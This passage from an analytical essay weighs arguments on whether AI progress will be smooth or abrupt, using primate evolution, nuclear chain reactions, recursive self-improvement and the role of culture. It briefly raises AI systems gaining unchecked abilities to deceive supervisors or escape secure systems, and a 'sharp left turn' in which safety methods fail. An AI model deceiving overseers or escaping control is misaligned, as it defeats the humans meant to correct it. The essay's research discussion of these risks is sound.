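In the comments, Ngo restated the problem as a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He asked whether they would get there much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards no, but thought Christiano would say yes.

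The breeders would probably have enough time. For chimpanzees, 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations. If the heritability of a trait were one-half, and individuals one standard deviation above average had 0.6 per cent more offspring, the trait could shift by about 12 standard deviations in that time. Breeders could select much more strongly than that. By comparison, hominin brain size took three million years to increase by about 11 standard deviations.

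The breeders would have a more serious problem if the monkeys had no useful differences to select. If monkeys showed small differences in culture or foresight that led towards civilisation, the breeders could select for them and progress might be smooth. If such differences led nowhere until several other abilities were in place, the breeders would wait a long time and then see a jump. Weak selection for innovation would explain why natural selection did not have the same effect as this breeding programme, but it is little evidence about whether the breeders would have seen smooth progress or a jump.

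### Would developers miss an important idea?

Ngo also put the chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI at only 30 per cent. Researchers have neglected good ideas before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, the field dismissed neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee.

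Growing computing power could make such an oversight more serious. If a new idea works better with more computing power, finding it late causes a bigger jump than finding it on time, because more computing power is available by then. If computing power can instead make up for missing ideas, its steady growth will keep progress smooth between discoveries. Ngo guesses that ideas now mainly help researchers exploit computing power, which would make jumps more likely, but he says he is very uncertain.

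Commenting on the essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why these doubts had changed Ngo's mind so little. If Christiano is right only when the answer to both questions is yes, and the answers are independent, he has a 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, chance of being right. Kokotajlo thought an 85 per cent chance that Christiano was wrong should move Ngo much closer to expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was criticising a rebuttal to one piece of support for a broader argument. With each step away from that argument, he was less sure that the dispute was about the right thing, and it left out more of the other considerations.

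Another reader took a yes to the chimpanzee question as support for a jump, because if simple changes can greatly improve a chimpanzee, they may also greatly improve a neural network. In the calculation of 85 per cent, a yes counted against a jump. Both readings are possible, because Christiano's argument implies that evolution overlooked simple changes, and Yudkowsky expects AI developers to find changes of that sort.

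Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple changes must have existed, or humans could hardly have evolved. He thought the comparison with AI depends on what people select for, rather than on how good they are at finding improvements. Shah would expect smooth progress even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they selected AI systems for usefulness. He gave the example of a physicist who learns abstract algebra quickly because a problem in physics requires it. The physicist's skill at algebra would jump, but it would be strange to call the earlier lack of skill an oversight, since the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra.

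Shah also doubted that less capable researchers would produce more jumps, because a deep understanding of nature can make a sudden advance possible, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that researchers can be clever enough to find a powerful idea and still spend years pursuing the wrong ones while computing power builds up.

Shah agreed with Christiano about breeding monkeys, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. This is a significant concession, because without such signs breeders cannot select for these traits, even if they know exactly what they want.

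### Do developers select for research ability?

Shah told Ngo that Ngo's case would be much stronger if he could show that developers were not selecting for intelligence or culture. The best candidate for an example is what Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification", in which developers train AI on something easier to measure than the ability they want and hope that the ability will develop too. This happened in 2020 with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text.

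Language models still begin by learning to predict text. Developers then train them on tasks they can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. Research includes tasks that are much harder to grade, such as choosing a question, noticing that a result looks odd and knowing when to abandon an idea. Some of the abilities that make a good researcher may therefore be by-products within a training run, just as inventiveness may have been in humans. Christiano's own reasoning implies that abilities nobody selects for can improve suddenly.

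Developers select for research ability between training runs. Their staff use the models for research, notice where the models fail and change the next round of training. This is much closer to breeding monkeys for civilisation than to natural selection. But a company releases only a few major models a year, and each run may change a model a great deal before anyone tries it on real research. Progress should be smooth if releases are frequent and differ only slightly, but a single run with a hundred times as much computing power could produce a jump even if the developers were aiming for research ability.

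People can also make up for the skills an AI lacks. Ngo notes that an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. This supports Christiano's argument, because the economic value of AI could rise gradually even if some of the underlying skills appear abruptly.

Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that developers measure and sell, and less reassuring about dangerous ones they neither want nor check for. Customers have no reason to pay for the ability to deceive a supervisor or break out of a secure computer system, and developers who test only for useful work could miss a sudden increase in either.

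### Smooth and abrupt gains so far

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about how to interpret AI's past progress. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He argued that it contained little new but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano replied that earlier Go programs were often largely the work of one programmer, so a leap was unsurprising when a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected leaps to become rarer as companies spent enormous sums on AI and used up the easy improvements.

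Christiano also argued that if an obscure prototype could suddenly transform the world, we should already see products go from nothing to $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky did not expect that, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep even a very capable system from earning so much so quickly. This makes his view hard to test before such a transformation happens. He said he would not have the right to be very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years, or if they improved massively in two.

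Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting in 2021, that would give less than $320 million in 2026. AI coding tools now earn billions of dollars a year, so growth has been much faster than he guessed. But the growth came through a long series of better models, which fits his broader view that AI progress would be gradual.

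In mathematics, the same progress can look smooth or abrupt depending on which AI systems are compared. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest of six problems for the world's best school students. The top AI system solved four in 2024 and five in 2025, and AFP reported full marks for two Chinese companies' systems in July 2026. By that count, progress was very steady. But the 2024 system specialized in formal proofs, whereas general language models achieved the 2025 scores. Until late 2024, the best general models could barely reason through a long problem, and about eight months later two reached the gold-medal standard.

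That rapid improvement gives Yudkowsky some support. Language models had absorbed more mathematics than any student before developers trained them to reason at length, so they had a great deal of knowledge to use once they could reason better. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 per cent. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two. This is modest evidence, and it concerns how soon AI would reach a certain level, not whether it would get there in a jump.

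Some apparent jumps come from how people measure performance. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 98 per cent per step it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 61 per cent. The model has improved steadily at each step, but someone who looks only at finished tasks sees it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The change is still real, because a customer may care only about finished tasks.

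Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Christiano's prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks has held up better, but general language models still took only about two years to go from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics. There were many intermediate versions, but institutions had little time to respond to each one.

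World output has not yet begun the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires, so the dispute is still open by that measure. If AI comes to do most human work within the next few years, growth may become much faster before the doubling can finish. The takeoff would then count as fast by his test, even if every model had been only a little better than the last.

### When AI improves AI

Some people who expect a fast takeoff say that smooth progress so far is not much evidence against their view, because they expected a jump only once AI became good enough to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in a reactor's design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 1,000 generations and have almost certainly died out after 10,000.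 If each produces 1.001 on average, they increase to about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and about 22 million after 10,000.

Christiano answered that before any AI can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one will be able to do so in a month, and it would have started first. He expects AI to speed up the whole field gradually. Once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year, so even a gradual takeoff could finish very quickly. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people hold back from using AI to improve AI and then change their minds.

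For this reason, Ngo suggests that comparing both men's forecasts with slower ones would be more useful. One example is the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI will make the world's growth faster but still steady. The comparison with chimpanzees does little to help us choose among these forecasts, because no hominin ever redesigned its own brain.

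## Does human evolution show large returns to better minds?

Natural selection changed hominid brains for millions of years, but hominids couldn't redesign their own brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses that history to estimate what would happen if a mind could redesign itself. He sees no sign that each gain in hominid intelligence took evolution longer than the last. If a blind process produced gains at a steady pace, he argues, a self-improving mind should accelerate, because it would get better at improving itself.

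### When does improvement sustain itself?

Yudkowsky uses a number, *k*, to make his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction more precise. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. For AI, it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, assuming all improvements are equally large. When *k* is below 1, one improvement leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, including itself, which is two if *k* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. At *k* = 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 each round of improvements is larger than the one before.

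The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. The reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. The rest, called prompt neutrons, gave a *k* of only 0.9946 on their own. If they had given 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's change to its own code is like a prompt neutron, and an improvement that needs a new chip factory is like a late one. Yudkowsky expects prompt improvements alone to give a *k* well above 1.

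He contrasts this with two other possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each gain takes many times as much effort as the last. Chess programs behave like this if nobody improves the software, since each equal rise in playing strength takes several times as much computing power as the one before. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate.

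### What if a mind supplied the effort?

Nobody can measure *k* from fossils, so Yudkowsky asks how much ability a given amount of selection produced. He uses intervals of about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to us. Judging from brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, he thinks progress was steady or slightly accelerating, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

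Natural selection improved human minds at a pace that didn't depend on their ability, whereas a mind that improves itself does so at a pace set by its ability. The table shows how much difference this makes for four possible relationships between ability and the total effort spent so far on improving it.

| How ability depends on total effort | If effort is steady | If effort is proportional to ability |
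|---|---|---|
| Each equal gain takes ten times the total effort | Progress slows | Progress still slows |
| Doubling ability takes four times the effort | Progress slows | Progress is steady |
| Doubling ability takes twice the effort | Progress is steady | Growth is exponential |
| Doubling the effort quadruples ability | Progress speeds up | Ability grows without limit in a finite time |

Yudkowsky thinks evolution followed something like the third or fourth row. The second row shows that a mind can keep improving itself forever without exploding, because each doubling of its ability takes longer than the last.

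We can't tell which row is right from the steadiness of the hominid record, because five million years is only about 1 per cent of the time that animals have had brains, and all four relationships look almost straight over such a short stretch. The size of the gain is more informative. If selection for intelligence had been constant since the first brains, the last 1 per cent of the effort should have added 2 per cent or less to ability in every row. If humans are much more than 2 per cent abler than apes, then either returns rose even more steeply than in the fourth row, selection for intelligence became much stronger, or most of the difference comes from culture rather than from individual minds.

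### Why did brains grow instead of shrinking?

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominid brains instead became several times larger. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting because they use so much more of it.

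This is a stricter test than it may seem. Suppose the amount of thinking is the brain's size multiplied by its efficiency, and the brain's burden on the body is proportional to its size. If every doubling of thinking adds the same benefit, better wiring doesn't change the best brain size. Better wiring favors a larger brain only if returns diminish more slowly than that. So if better wiring caused the brain to grow, the reproductive returns to thinking were better than the returns in a fizzle.

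But brains could have grown for other reasons. In the same calculation, a richer diet that halved the burden of feeding brain tissue would double the best brain size, even if the wiring never improved and every doubling of thinking added the same benefit. Culture could also have favored bigger brains by giving people more to remember. Fossils preserve little evidence of how a brain's cells were connected, so they can't show how much of the growth came from better wiring.

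In *New report*, his summary of the paper, Yudkowsky warns that the growth of the brain doesn't show how much cleverer a larger brain makes its owner. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, because size alone could have changed much faster. He does conclude that evolution didn't need a brain a hundred times larger to produce human intelligence. An AI might likewise make large gains with existing computers.

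In our own species, however, brain size seems to have stayed the same for about 300,000 years, which by the same reasoning suggests that larger brains no longer brought enough benefit to outweigh their disadvantages. Yudkowsky accepts that either extra thinking or extra neurons may have become less valuable. Difficult births could have limited head size, but he doubts that this limit was strict, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. The returns to brain size therefore seem to have levelled off before the period when technology changed most.

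### Why did no other species catch up?

Yudkowsky argues that if later gains in intelligence were much harder than earlier ones, other species should have caught up while the leading species struggled to improve. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has taken over the world with a far better poison. By the same logic, chimpanzees should have developed a simple form of language during the long time our ancestors took to develop complex grammar.

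This assumes that chimpanzees were under similar pressure, which Christiano denies. If he is right, they would have stayed behind whether further gains were easy or hard, so their failure to catch up is weak evidence about returns to intelligence.

Humans also had close rivals until recently. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, were still alive 50,000 years ago, as were Denisovans, a related group in Asia. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, discuss a warning from the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that a trait can look unique only because every other lineage that had it died out. Neanderthals aren't a perfect counterexample to human uniqueness, because they inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor they shared with us. Still, the two lineages evolved largely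 apart for at least 350,000 years, and neither got as far ahead of the other as humans have of chimpanzees.

### How slowly do mutations spread?

Yudkowsky also uses genetics to put an upper bound on how hard later gains could have become. Most new mutations that give their carriers a reproductive advantage disappear by chance while they are rare. If carriers average 1.03 surviving children for everyone else's 1, an advantage *s* of 3 per cent, the first carrier has about a 36 per cent chance of passing on no copies in the simplest model. The chance that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is about 2*s*, or 6 per cent.

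If it does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to rise from about 1/*N* to about *N*, where *N* is the size of the population. That is an increase by a factor of *N*². Since the ratio grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation, the process takes roughly

2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, this comes to 875 generations, or about 22,000 years.

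Mutations that depend on one another take even longer to spread. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to people who already have another one. While only 1 per cent of people have the other mutation, the average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and the new mutation has a one in a thousand chance of spreading through the population. Such changes therefore have to spread more or less one after another. At 875 generations each, only about 270 would fit since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, although many unrelated mutations could spread at once. This limit may be why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

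The arithmetic also means that mutations with tiny advantages spread very slowly, if at all. Yudkowsky infers that the reproductive return to each improvement can't have fallen very far during human evolution, or that evolution would have nearly stopped.

The limit is quite loose, however. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives a more general formula for the chance that a mutation takes over:

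(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

This chance is close to 2*s* when *Ns* is large, and approaches 1/*N*, the chance for a mutation with no advantage, as *s* approaches zero. In a population of 10,000, selection therefore starts to matter at an advantage of around 0.01 per cent. To spread through that population in the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*, a mutation would need an advantage of about 0.026 per cent, less than a hundredth of the 3 per cent in Yudkowsky's example. So the return to each mutation could have fallen a hundredfold without stopping evolution. Selection can also change a trait by making many existing variants slightly more or less common, without any of them having to spread to everyone.

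Slow evolution supports Yudkowsky's argument in another way. Engineers can design parts that work only in combination, so they should find better minds more easily than evolution did. Evolution is known to have produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, mostly in molecular machines, because half a wheel is seldom useful. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build a mind like *Homo erectus*'s, then another 90 to reach ours, because the two species share most of their brain structures.

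That comparison works only if engineers build abilities in roughly the same order as evolution did. Language models learned from text that people had written, so they picked up grammar and a great deal of science without first learning the skills of an ape. So the time evolution took between two stages in the fossil record is a poor guide to how long a language model's next improvement will take.

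### Stronger selection, mate choice and luck

Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains almost certainly intensified. Once hominids began to compete through intelligence, differences in intelligence would have affected reproduction more. The record could then show steady gains even if returns were diminishing sharply. If each gain took five times as much selection as the last, and selection also became five times as strong each time, the gains would arrive at regular intervals. To match that progress, an AI developer would have to multiply its effort by five for each new gain.

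Yudkowsky replies that more selection should have produced a wider gap between chimpanzee and human minds, since every mutation that spread must have brought a real advantage. But this assumes that a given gain in ability was always worth the same number of extra children. If that number rose, mutations that added less and less ability could still spread. Yudkowsky accepts this point for runaway mate choice, in which everyone wants the partner who seems slightly cleverer than the rest. A small mental improvement then brings a large reproductive reward, but an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better.

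Luck may also have made intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, so we can't infer from our own existence that evolution usually produces intelligence.

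The timing of evolution offers a partial check. Yudkowsky imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so hardly anyone succeeds. Those who do will have spent about the same time on each lock, on average, because all five successes had to fit into five hours. If human intelligence depended on several extremely unlikely steps, we should expect those steps to be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took six million years or less is under 1 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that evolving from apes to humans was probably about as easy as it looks.

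Many researchers have assumed that human intelligence was hard to evolve. Mills and colleagues compare eight published lists of possible hard steps, and all of them include the origin of *Homo sapiens* or of human intelligence. A hard step is easier to reconcile with the speed of recent human evolution if the wait for it began long before our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from something like a flatworm, so their level of intelligence seems fairly easy to reach. The step from there to human intelligence could be easy or hard. If moderately clever animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before one lineage happened to take a hard step, the last few million years would show only the rapid progress that followed.

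Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps, and propose that complex life could not evolve until the environment became suitable. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the hard-steps model on the grounds that it would also explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. This dispute matters less for AI than for astronomy, because engineers may find a step easy even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to take it, and they can study a brain that already works.

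### Children are not discoveries

Even if better minds kept bringing large rewards during human evolution, those rewards came in the form of more children. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child. To predict an intelligence explosion, we need to know how much a better mind adds to research, especially research on improving minds further.

The two returns would be similar if the best inventors had also raised the most children. But others could usually copy an invention, so selection probably rewarded memory, skill at copying and good judgement about other people more reliably than inventiveness. In that case, the fossil record mostly measures the value of those abilities. Stone tools record invention more directly, though very incompletely, and they gained very little complexity while most brain growth occurred.

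Unlike many everyday problems, research also gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. Outwitting a rival is as useful today as it was a million years ago, but there is nothing to gain from discovering penicillin again. A commenter on *New report* pointed to the physics laboratory CERN, where thousands of people may work for 20 years to produce a single paper. A mind could therefore get steadily better at research and still make discoveries at a constant rate.

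Some of the benefit must have carried over to research, since brains that evolved among hunters can do physics. But that doesn't show how much research ability each improvement to the brain added, or whether later improvements added more or less than earlier ones.

### How much room is there above us?

If evolution hardly selected for invention, the fossil record is weak evidence about the returns that matter for AI, but there may be much room to improve on human inventiveness. Yudkowsky finds it extraordinary that people can play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting predators, and points out that most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and add that an AI could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is only five years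 old.

MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's suggestion that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Bostrom reasons that the first species able to start one would do so before evolving much further. The long delay before farming complicates this, because people had many thousands of generations in which to become cleverer than the minimum. But if selection for scientific ability was weak, they could have gone all that time without getting much better at science.

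In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles draws the opposite conclusion from weak selection. He argues that culture freed people from natural selection, so no species anywhere will evolve to be much cleverer than we are. Ancient DNA casts doubt on the premise, since genetic predictors of test results kept shifting long after culture began. Even if Miles is right that evolution would stop at our level, that doesn't show that engineers would have to stop there too.

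There would probably be room for minds better than ours even if selection had strongly favoured inventors. Selection has made cheetahs very fast, but cars are faster because engineers don't have to build them out of muscle. Brains have to run on food, pass through the birth canal and learn everything in one lifetime. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips perform billions of steps in that time. Weak selection for invention is a further reason to think better minds are possible.

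Yudkowsky's two arguments are hard to use together at full strength. If evolution strongly rewarded the kind of thinking that research needs, hominid history is good evidence about the returns to better minds, but we may already be fairly well adapted for research. If evolution rewarded other kinds of thinking, there is more room to improve on human researchers, but hominid history is weaker evidence about how quickly a mind could improve. One can combine the arguments by supposing that evolution improved general reasoning but did little for the special skills of research. Hominid history would then be informative only to the extent that general reasoning limits research.

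### Does room mean speed?

Wild cattle produced only enough milk for their calves, and breeders have since raised yields many times over. There was enormous room for improvement, but yields didn't explode, because cows that gave more milk didn't make people better at breeding cows. Improved AI could be better at developing AI, so it might use up the room for improvement faster. How much faster depends on how hard each improvement is.

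How long AI takes to reach a given level depends on whether each improvement takes more or less time than the last, not just on how much room there is to improve. Suppose AI can become about a thousand times as capable as people, which takes ten doublings, and the first doubling takes two years. If every doubling takes equally long, AI gets there in 20 years. If each takes half as long as the one before, it gets there in just under four. If each takes twice as long, it needs more than 2,000 years.

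An intelligence explosion also need not begin exactly when AI overtakes us. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that human intelligence is just one point on a scale that also includes cockroaches and mice. There may be a tipping point somewhere on that scale, but we might build a machine smarter than ourselves that still falls short of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse separate the question of how much more efficient AI training could become from how quickly that could happen. To address the first, they compare a rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning, 10²⁴ operations, with the 10²⁹ that a future human-level language model might need for training. On those figures, training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They think the ultimate limit is probably far beyond that.

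To assess speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings. Most inventions that help their own inventors fail this test. The first successful office photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but the effect was tiny and quickly died out. AI could also fail the test if the first generation of artificial researchers doubled the performance of the second, but the second improved the third by only 50 per cent. Past improvements in several kinds of software suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance. On that basis, they estimate a roughly even chance that AI research would accelerate without more hardware.

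## Was the rise of humans a one-time gain from culture?

A child who grew up alone on an island would not invent writing, let alone a computer chip. Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do comes from knowledge that people stored and passed on. If learning to accumulate knowledge was the decisive step, it may happen only once. An AI with a better mind than ours would still be useful, but it might not gain the kind of lead over us that we gained over chimpanzees, because we already store and pass on knowledge.

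In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) describes two "zero-to-one" differences, abilities that humans have and chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, which lets humans describe things they have never seen, and technology that each generation improves. Vinding argues that gaining such an ability is a bigger change than any later improvement. For example, physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could only make the predictions slightly better.

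Vinding adds that most of this leap took place between early humans and people today, long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That fits the archaeological evidence, since brains reached modern size about 300,000 years ago and nearly all of our technology is much younger. But more zero-to-one steps may remain. Nobody could have listed writing as a missing step before it existed. The ability to copy a skill directly from one AI to another would be another such step, since humans can't do that at all.

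Vinding also uses chess to question how much room there is above human ability. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A beginner might be rated 300, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600, which puts the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. However, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to win less than 2 per cent of the available points, so even a relatively small gap can be decisive. Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play, and research has no known equivalent.

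### How far past the threshold are we?

In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the similar argument that better brains can't fully explain the Moon landing, because humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. He replied that these causes depend on one another, and that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

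His main answer is that we may have only just crossed the threshold. AIs might be able to hand over a complete skill and make thousands of copies of an Einstein who share one another's thoughts, neither of which people can do. If so, humans could be 1 per cent of the way past the threshold rather than 99 per cent.

The size of any further gain depends on how knowledge accumulates. Suppose each generation adds some share of what it learns to a permanent store. Nothing builds up if the share is zero, but if it is even 1 per cent, a small population will eventually know more than a huge one that stores nothing. Raising the share from 1 to 100 per cent makes the store grow a hundred times as fast, which is an enormous gain but arguably less important than the change from zero to 1 per cent.

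Now suppose that people share everything they discover, but each generation forgets part of what it inherited. If each generation keeps half, their store of knowledge levels off at twice what one generation discovers. If it keeps 90 per cent, the store levels off at ten times that amount, and if it keeps 99.9 per cent, at a thousand times. In this case, most of the gain comes from retaining almost everything, which is where computers have the greatest advantage over people.

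Yudkowsky also mentions that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did, which would be odd if speech were the only threshold that mattered. He admits that growth records can't easily confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains, but he finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important thresholds.

### Did culture remove a waste that AI doesn't have?

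The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities took off suddenly, but thinks the cause does not apply to AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to people who expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and, at the same time, the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often cite human evolution as a precedent.

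In Pope's account, evolution was extremely wasteful because nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. The next generation inherited genes that natural selection had changed only slightly. Culture let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned, so progress began to depend on how fast brains learn instead of how fast genes change.

Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second. A generation of 20 years lasts about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.26 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If culture keeps only one in 10,000 of those updates, about 126,000 still last per generation.

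This treats one update to a brain as worth about as much as a generation of natural selection. Pope suspects the brain update is worth more, but it could easily be worth less. A generation of selection tests many gene variants in thousands of bodies, whereas most of what a brain learns is about things like where the path is slippery or who is in a bad mood.

The timing is a bigger problem for Pope's explanation. Paige and Perreault estimate that people depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, and that toolmakers have added only about eleven steps to their most complicated methods since then. If culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes throughout that period, stone tools should have advanced more. The share of learning that lasted was probably far below one in 10,000 for most of prehistory. At one in a billion, culture would have been barely faster than genes.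 So the explanation also requires something that raised the share, such as more contact between groups, and the share could have risen gradually.

Pope claims that AI developers don't waste learning the way evolution did. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of models from scratch, delete them all, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large model. When OpenAI developed GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's abilities from versions trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the design tuning used as much computing power as the final training run.

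Developers usually train each new model from scratch. But if every model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one. Even perfect reuse of that work would save little, so developers probably can't get a sudden leap just by recycling old training runs.

Models also learn things while people are using them, but much of that is lost. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, suggested testing this by explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model has retained it. The loss resembles what happens when an animal dies and what it learned dies with it. Most of what a model learns in a conversation is trivial or private, but so was most of what a forager learned in a day. If human culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, which is Pope's own figure, AIs that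 kept one part in 100 would accumulate a hundred times as much from the same amount of learning.

### Did culture start a new kind of search?

Kulveit also disputes Pope's biology. Animals have many ways to pass on what they have learned or built. Parents teach their young, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys may have plenty of capacity for imitation, since they have "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. Kulveit asks why evolution didn't exploit the passing on of learning long ago if more of it was so valuable.

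Pope answered that other animals' methods have reached their limits. Those methods give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture can keep growing. That describes the difference well, but it doesn't explain why only humans developed this kind of culture.

Kulveit thinks culture mattered because it was a second evolutionary process. Ideas vary, compete and spread between brains much faster than genes can, and they outlive the people who hold them. Through this process, humans found ways to use fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. In Kulveit's account, evolution happened to produce a new way of searching for useful things, rather than a way to pass on more data.

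To show why the difference matters, Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises a person's fitness by half. People might go a million years without happening on the string, even though their memories were good enough to teach it. Once someone found it, progress would be abrupt, though people's capacity to learn and teach had not changed. If culture began in a similar way, AIs might also stumble on something that starts a new search.

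The long delay before farming is also hard to explain on this account. A new search may begin suddenly and still take hundreds of thousands of years to find much. Kulveit's more modest conclusion is better supported. We don't know how culture took off, so we can't rule out something similar in AI. This is a good objection to Pope's view that forecasters should ignore human evolution altogether, but it gives little reason to expect a leap in AI.

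Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running rapid biological experiments to improve at bioengineering. He expects either to have a smaller effect than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than any before it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, arguing that human culture worked in just these ways, because people learned to train other people and created material to train them with. He expects research would go orders of magnitude faster if AI could do a human researcher's job at a computer's speed and in many copies. The takeoff would then last a few years at most, compared with centuries for industrial civilisation and millennia for farming, and he calls that "a sharp enough left turn".

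Pope and Mowshowitz disagree partly about what "sharp left turn" means. In a comment on the *Response*, Pope points out that it requires safety methods to fail as well as a fast takeoff. They also disagree about whether the human leap makes a leap in AI more likely. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, we would think a leap in AI less likely, so the leap that did happen must make us think one more likely. Pope replies that culture would have caused the human leap whether or not minds in general tend to improve in leaps, so the human leap isn't evidence about that tendency.

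They may both be nearly right. Suppose the human leap was certain if minds tend to improve in leaps, and 80 per cent likely if they don't. Observing the leap should then multiply the odds that minds tend to improve this way by 1.25, which is weak evidence. Pope's argument works only if the second figure is close to 100 per cent. That seems too high, given that chimpanzees, crows and whales learn from one another and none has made a similar leap.

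### What can one brain design do?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, gives more credit to the individual mind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with a single brain design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. People also get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot after a few hours of practice, without an engineer redesigning their brains.

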